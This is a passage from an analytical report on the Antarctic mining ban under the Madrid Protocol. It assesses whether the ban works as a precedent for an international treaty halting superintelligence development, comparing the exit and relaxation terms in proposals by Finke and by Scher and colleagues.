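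A dispute over the deep seabed suggests how governments may behave when they want minerals more urgently. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, where most states accept that the International Seabed Authority decides who may mine. The Russian Federation (2025) objected at the Authority that July, arguing that the United States had signed a 1994 agreement on seabed mining and must not undermine it, even though it had not joined the underlying Law of the Sea Convention.

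The order does not authorise mining in Antarctica. The American position there is different because the United States has ratified the Madrid Protocol, and its own 1990 Act still makes Antarctic mining illegal for Americans. A president who wanted to allow it would need Congress to change the law. The order matters more as evidence of the government's attitude. The United States had long tolerated an international process for licensing mines, but decided to bypass that process once it considered the minerals strategically important. Flamm and Hemmings also note that the Antarctic agreements do not explicitly cover the deep seabed of the Southern Ocean, so a company might try to argue that the ban does not apply there.

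The 2026 treaty meeting, held in Hiroshima in May, did not change the ban. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), a four-page summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reaffirmed the Treaty's principles of peaceful use and scientific cooperation but did not mention mining. Little can be concluded from that omission in such a short document. The parties welcomed a report on American inspections that January, which included Russian and Chinese stations. The inspections show that the inspection system still works between rivals, though inspecting a station reveals little about a survey ship at sea. The parties could not agree to give emperor penguins special protection, because China and Russia opposed a proposal that nearly all the others supported, according to Jiji Press's *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. The consensus rule that blocked this proposal would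 also block any attempt to lift the mining ban before 2048, as well as the stronger ban that Flamm and Hemmings want.

### Whether the ban has met a real test

Mining in Antarctica would be very expensive. William Muntean of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains why in *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica* (2026). He cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that oil would have to cost more than $200 a barrel for extraction to be profitable. The highest price ever recorded was about $150, in 2008.

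On land, a mining company would have to get through ice up to three miles thick. At sea, it would face winds of over 100 miles an hour, a new storm system almost every week, and icebergs that can be larger than a city. Sea ice shrank from nearly seven million square miles in September 2025, when even heavy icebreakers could not have worked in much of the region, to under a million in February 2026. The nearest inhabited continent, South America, is 1,000 kilometres away. Only about 1,500 people stay in Antarctica through the winter, and it has no commercial port, airport or hospital, so the company would have to build almost everything it needed.

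The $200 figure is one person's estimate, and it can't be very precise because nobody knows where the oil is or how much there might be. But it agrees with the much more detailed modelling that the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published in 1989. Muntean considers these natural obstacles much more important than the legal ones.

If that is right, the absence of mines is very weak evidence that the ban is strong. A rule shows its strength when someone has a strong reason to break it and does not, and no oil company has yet had such a reason in Antarctica. OTA had expected no oil production before about 2019, even if CRAMRA came into force. For most of its life, the ban has therefore prohibited something that probably would not have happened anyway. Muntean himself describes making the ban permanent as a "cost-free" step for the United States, which reflects how little the country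 is giving up at present.

The ban on prospecting is a better test, because OTA expected prospecting to begin fairly soon under CRAMRA. No private company seems to have prospected openly since 1998, but Russia has kept surveying. It has called the work science, and has neither drilled for oil nor claimed a right to extract it. The ban seems to have limited how far Russia would go and what it would admit to, but not to have stopped it from gathering the information.

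Defenders of the ban have a good reply to the charge that it is untested. They can argue that incentives to mine in Antarctica are weak partly because of the ban. If companies could obtain permits, some would spend money on surveys, on equipment that can withstand ice, and on lobbyists to protect those investments. After a few decades there might be a small industry with workers, investors and friendly governments, and a ban would be far harder to pass or keep. Flamm and Hemmings similarly write that giving up something that has not begun is relatively easy and "low-cost".

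The argument fits private companies fairly well, since OTA found that American companies would stay away without an established legal regime. But it is hard to say how much the ban has kept them away. Companies had no such regime before 1991 either, and Muntean attributes much of their legal difficulty to the 1959 Treaty, under which they lack secure property rights and can be inspected by competitors' governments.

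The ban also cannot stop costs from falling as the oil industry gains experience of deep water and icebergs elsewhere. At the opening of the 2024 treaty meeting in Kochi, the Indian scientist Shailesh Nayak warned that mining technology was advancing "rapidly", Daily Maverick (2024) reported. A state-owned company might not wait for costs to fall, and Muntean accepts that one with little concern for its reputation or the environment could be an exception to his forecast. The reply is weakest for states that own such companies, because they can pay for exploration without expecting a profit. Russia has funded surveys for decades, although it cannot lawfully mine without the other parties' agreement until 2053 at the earliest.

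## Whether the Antarctic ban supports an indefinite halt to AI development

### Who has cited the ban

People who write about halting AI rarely mention the Antarctic mining ban. The clearest use of it is by a contributor to an online forum on AI risk, who listed it among things that states have banned, successfully so far, before anyone did them. The list also includes national claims in Antarctica, nuclear weapons on the seabed and in space, military bases on the Moon, and human cloning. The contributor described the research behind the list as very shallow.

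Another participant objected that a crime needs means, motive and opportunity, and that each item on the list seemed to lack at least one. This person asked how many of the bans had held after the activity became practical and very profitable. The list's author conceded the point for some items but defended the Antarctic one, writing that states had been about to agree on how much each country could mine but banned mining at the last minute instead.

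This is roughly right about the timing, although CRAMRA would have set no national quotas. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the late switch shows only that governments took mining seriously enough to spend six years writing rules for it. OTA found little sign that any company had a motive to mine. The author claimed little for the list, and acknowledged that a serious study might find that nothing like a pre-emptive ban on advanced AI had ever happened.

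The detailed proposals for halting AI draw mostly on arms control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt. They discuss precedents for every article, but the Madrid Protocol is not among them. Their example of banning a technology in advance is the protocol on blinding laser weapons. They model much of the rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American-Soviet START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

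Other writers choose similar precedents. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) cites calls for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Pearce, 2025) looks to the International Criminal Court for lessons. These choices are sensible because arms treaties have to restrain rivals who already have the means and a reason to cheat.

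The Antarctic ban is more useful as a precedent for how a prohibition ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties but left out the 1991 Protocol. None of the surveyed treaties had specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. The Protocol comes close to having such criteria, since its mining ban stays in place until a binding legal regime for mining exists.

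The proposals were still far from adoption in late 2026. Finke describes efforts towards an agreement as at a very early stage, and reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urged Britain to lead a pause. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept the 2025 draft's central idea, a coalition that the United States and China would run by unanimous decision.

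### A counterexample to "never"

One modest argument is that the Antarctic ban disproves the claim that states never give up a valuable activity before trying it. *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, by the blogger natezsharpe, similarly argues that societies have sometimes refused dangerous technologies and could do so again.

The Antarctic ban shows that states can give up a legal option that some of them want to keep. The treaty parties did so before anyone had opened a mine. But the option was probably worth very little, so the ban doesn't disprove the claim that states never give up anything they know to be valuable.

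Other cases support the point better. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the major naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences they had not yet built, giving up a possible military advantage. Governments have also abandoned most of the thirty or so nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Such cases are easy to undercount because people are much less likely to remember weapons that states never built.

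OTA dismissed a mining ban as hopeless only about two years before the parties adopted one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed AI treaty does not exist. The Antarctic reversal is a reason not to treat that lack of will as permanent, though it is weak evidence that governments will change their minds about something as valuable as AI.

### The ban as a model for AI

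A much stronger argument would treat the ban as a model. States saw a dangerous activity coming, prohibited it before it began, and have not mined since, so they could do the same with frontier AI. Nobody appears to have worked this argument out in print, so the comparison below is original. Most of the conditions that made the mining ban possible do not hold for AI.

The mining ban put nobody out of business because there was no market for Antarctic mining, whereas AI already has companies, investors and users. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by Scher (2025), makes a similar contrast between AI and CFCs, the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned because they damage the ozone layer. The market for CFCs was then about $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion at the time of the talk. Comparing a market's size with the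 value of a company's shares is very rough, but the gap is enormous.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict an existing industry, whereas the Antarctic ban closed no working mines. Supporters of a halt can reply that superintelligence, like Antarctic mining in 1991, has no customers. The treaty would also let people keep using existing AI and would encourage specialised systems for fields such as medicine. But companies approach superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose models they sell. The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit.

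Governments can still shut down AI products that people already use. Muhammad Amir reports in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Amir treats this as evidence against a pause, because Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. The order shows that commercial success doesn't fully protect a product, but suspending one company's models is a much smaller step than stopping a whole industry from improving its products.

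The most damaging difference for the strong argument is what happens when talks fail. When Australia and France blocked CRAMRA, no mining followed, because a voluntary restraint was in place and mining was unprofitable anyway. They could therefore hold out for a ban at little risk. If a government blocked a treaty to regulate AI because it wanted a prohibition, companies would keep training more capable models during further negotiations, so copying Australia's tactics could allow the development they were meant to stop.

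A temporary halt during negotiations would fix this, much as the 1977 restraint on mining did. Finke proposes something similar, with limits in force from the start while the parties work out when to relax them. But the temporary halt would itself be hard to agree on. The Antarctic parties agreed to theirs easily because no mining was under way.

Even after an AI treaty took effect, deadlock would be less safe than in Antarctica. Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by about a factor of three each year. A fixed limit on computation would therefore allow more capable AI over time unless a ban on research stopped that progress. Their draft treaty would let the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China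 both approved it, so either country could bring back an outdated limit by doing nothing.

A single holdout would also matter far more under an AI halt than under the mining ban. If one state mined in Antarctica, it might pollute a stretch of coast and perhaps wreck the treaty system, but other states would be in no immediate danger. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China agreed to pause but there was no global enforcement, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities, even in countries that have not joined. The Madrid Protocol has no such provisions, and the states that adopted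 it did not need them.

Scher replies, reasonably, that nuclear weapons give a country power over its rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would destroy the country that built it too. A government that believed this would have no reason to refuse a halt, but one that thought it could control the system would have a very strong reason to build it. Amir argues that states already associate AI with survival and military advantage, and would not stop on trust.

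AI development compares best with Antarctic mining in how easy it is to detect. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as mines, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find any with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The supply of new chips is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and Scher estimates that roughly three factories produce the main processors for AI. Inspectors could watch those factories. Antarctic prospecting has no comparable supply limit, and Russia has surveyed there for decades, mostly with one ship.

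This reply works for large projects and for chips that do not exist yet. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and its drafters admit that clusters of fewer than 100 H100s could be quite hard to find. They estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China. Amir adds that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced advanced phone chips despite American export controls meant to prevent this. This shows that the supply can spread to new factories, but not that a country could hide one.

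The activity to be banned is also harder to define for AI than for mining. Article 7 of the Protocol bans mining in one sentence because the term is already well understood. The draft AI treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody could safely test. Its working rules therefore rely on substitutes, such as the amount of computation and a list of approved training methods, which officials would have to keep revising.

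The exemption for scientific research is the most dangerous part of the mining ban to copy in an AI treaty. Scientists can study Antarctic rock for decades without producing any oil, but in AI a research result can be the dangerous advance, because a better training method lets everyone build a more capable model with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind current language models cut the computation needed about sevenfold. They would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, while allowing work on particular applications.

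That line would probably cause the same trouble as the line between research and prospecting. A team could develop a training method for drug discovery and find that it also improved general models. Russia's surveys show how far a state can go under a scientific label, even with a ship that anyone can track. Algorithm research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, and Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Critics of an indefinite halt also fear that enforcing it would eventually require a worldwide police state, which nobody has worried about with Antarctica.

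The Protocol took effect more than six years after it was adopted. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell threefold a year, it would fall more than 700-fold in six years, and limits on computation set at adoption would be nearly useless. An AI treaty might take effect sooner, because it could start with only the United States and China, whereas the Protocol needed 26 ratifications. Governments could also act before ratification, as the United States did when it banned Antarctic mining by its own companies in 1990.

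Scher's talk cited past treaties to show that its proposed measures resemble things states have done before, so nobody should dismiss an AI ban as unthinkable. The Antarctic mining ban supports that limited claim, but not the stronger one, which Scher does not make, that past treaties make an AI ban normal or easy, because the conditions that kept the mining ban's economic cost low and made it stable are mostly missing for AI.

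### Grading the exit terms

Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens a treaty's limits, and judges such conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has passed. Preservation of sovereignty is how free a state remains to leave if it changes its mind. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and precedent is the condition's record in earlier treaties. Finke ranks the criteria in that order for an AI agreement, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

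Article 25 of the Protocol, which contains the rules for lifting the mining ban, gets mixed grades on this scale:

- Its accuracy is low to medium. The parties must agree on a way to judge whether mining is acceptable, which has some connection to safety. But the 2048 review date has none, and a state may leave because others failed to ratify an amendment, whatever the state of the environment.
- It preserves little sovereignty. No state can use the walk-out clause until the others have adopted an amendment and it has stalled.
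- Its verifiability is high, because dates, votes and ratifications are public. The parties could still argue over whether a new mining regime protected every state's interests.
- Its precedent is medium at best. The ban has lasted, but nobody has used the exit.

Article 25 therefore does best on the criterion Finke ranks third and worse on the two ranked above it. This trade-off suited Antarctica, where a ban that lasted too long would do little harm, but it would suit AI badly.

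| | Madrid Protocol | Finke's proposal | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Indefinite | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| What loosens the limits | A binding mining regime | Conditions that a new organisation proposes and the parties accept | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Exit for one state | Three-year wait after an amendment is adopted, then two years' notice | Four months' notice, for extraordinary events | Twelve months' notice, for extraordinary events |
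| What a leaver must give up | Nothing | Nothing specified | Large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

The difference in timing comes from how quickly a rival could act. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke lets members leave on four months' notice, which is soon enough for them to stay ahead. Under the Antarctic rule they would have to wait at least five years. Few governments would wait that long while an outsider overtook them, and many would break the treaty.

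But four months also gives the remaining members very little warning if the state that leaves is a superpower with its data centres already built. Scher and colleagues' draft deals with this better by requiring twelve months' notice and the surrender of chips. However, a superpower determined to leave probably would not hand over its chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

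The best-known condition for lifting an AI ban comes from the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. The statement, which Scher and colleagues quote, calls for a prohibition that would end only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supported building it. Such a prohibition is a moratorium, although nobody can say when its condition will be met.

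The Statement sets a better condition than Article 25 because it concerns whether the activity is safe. Article 25 mainly concerns whether states have agreed on rules, and states can agree on bad rules. But the Statement's condition is much harder to verify. It does not specify who counts as a scientist, how broad a consensus must be, or how to measure public support, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would contest every answer. An AI treaty could borrow the Antarctic requirement for a working legal regime and add a safety test for the regime to apply. Finke's proposed organisation would have roughly the job of applying that test.

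### A pause that becomes permanent

Some writers think certain kinds of AI should never be built. Others worry that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, points out that Germany extended its 2011 moratorium on nuclear power. Barnett also describes how American regulators kept tightening the rules on nuclear plants, so capacity has hardly grown since 1990 even though building new plants remains legal.

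The Antarctic record gives this worry some support, because governments replaced a restraint that was meant to be temporary with a ban that has no end date. However, they chose the ban after open debate, not by default. The default matters more now, because the ban stays in place unless governments lift it, which is very hard to do.

Keeping the mining ban longer than necessary would deprive the world of some expensive oil, but keeping a halt to AI too long could deprive it of medical and scientific advances worth far more. An AI halt could last too long if the public withheld support for ending it well after scientists were satisfied. Finke's five-year limit guards against this, because the restrictions end unless the parties agree to continue them. But it also means that a single government could end the halt by refusing to renew it, even if the danger remained. If superintelligence is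 as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, the Antarctic default is safer, but governments that doubt the danger would be much less likely to accept it.
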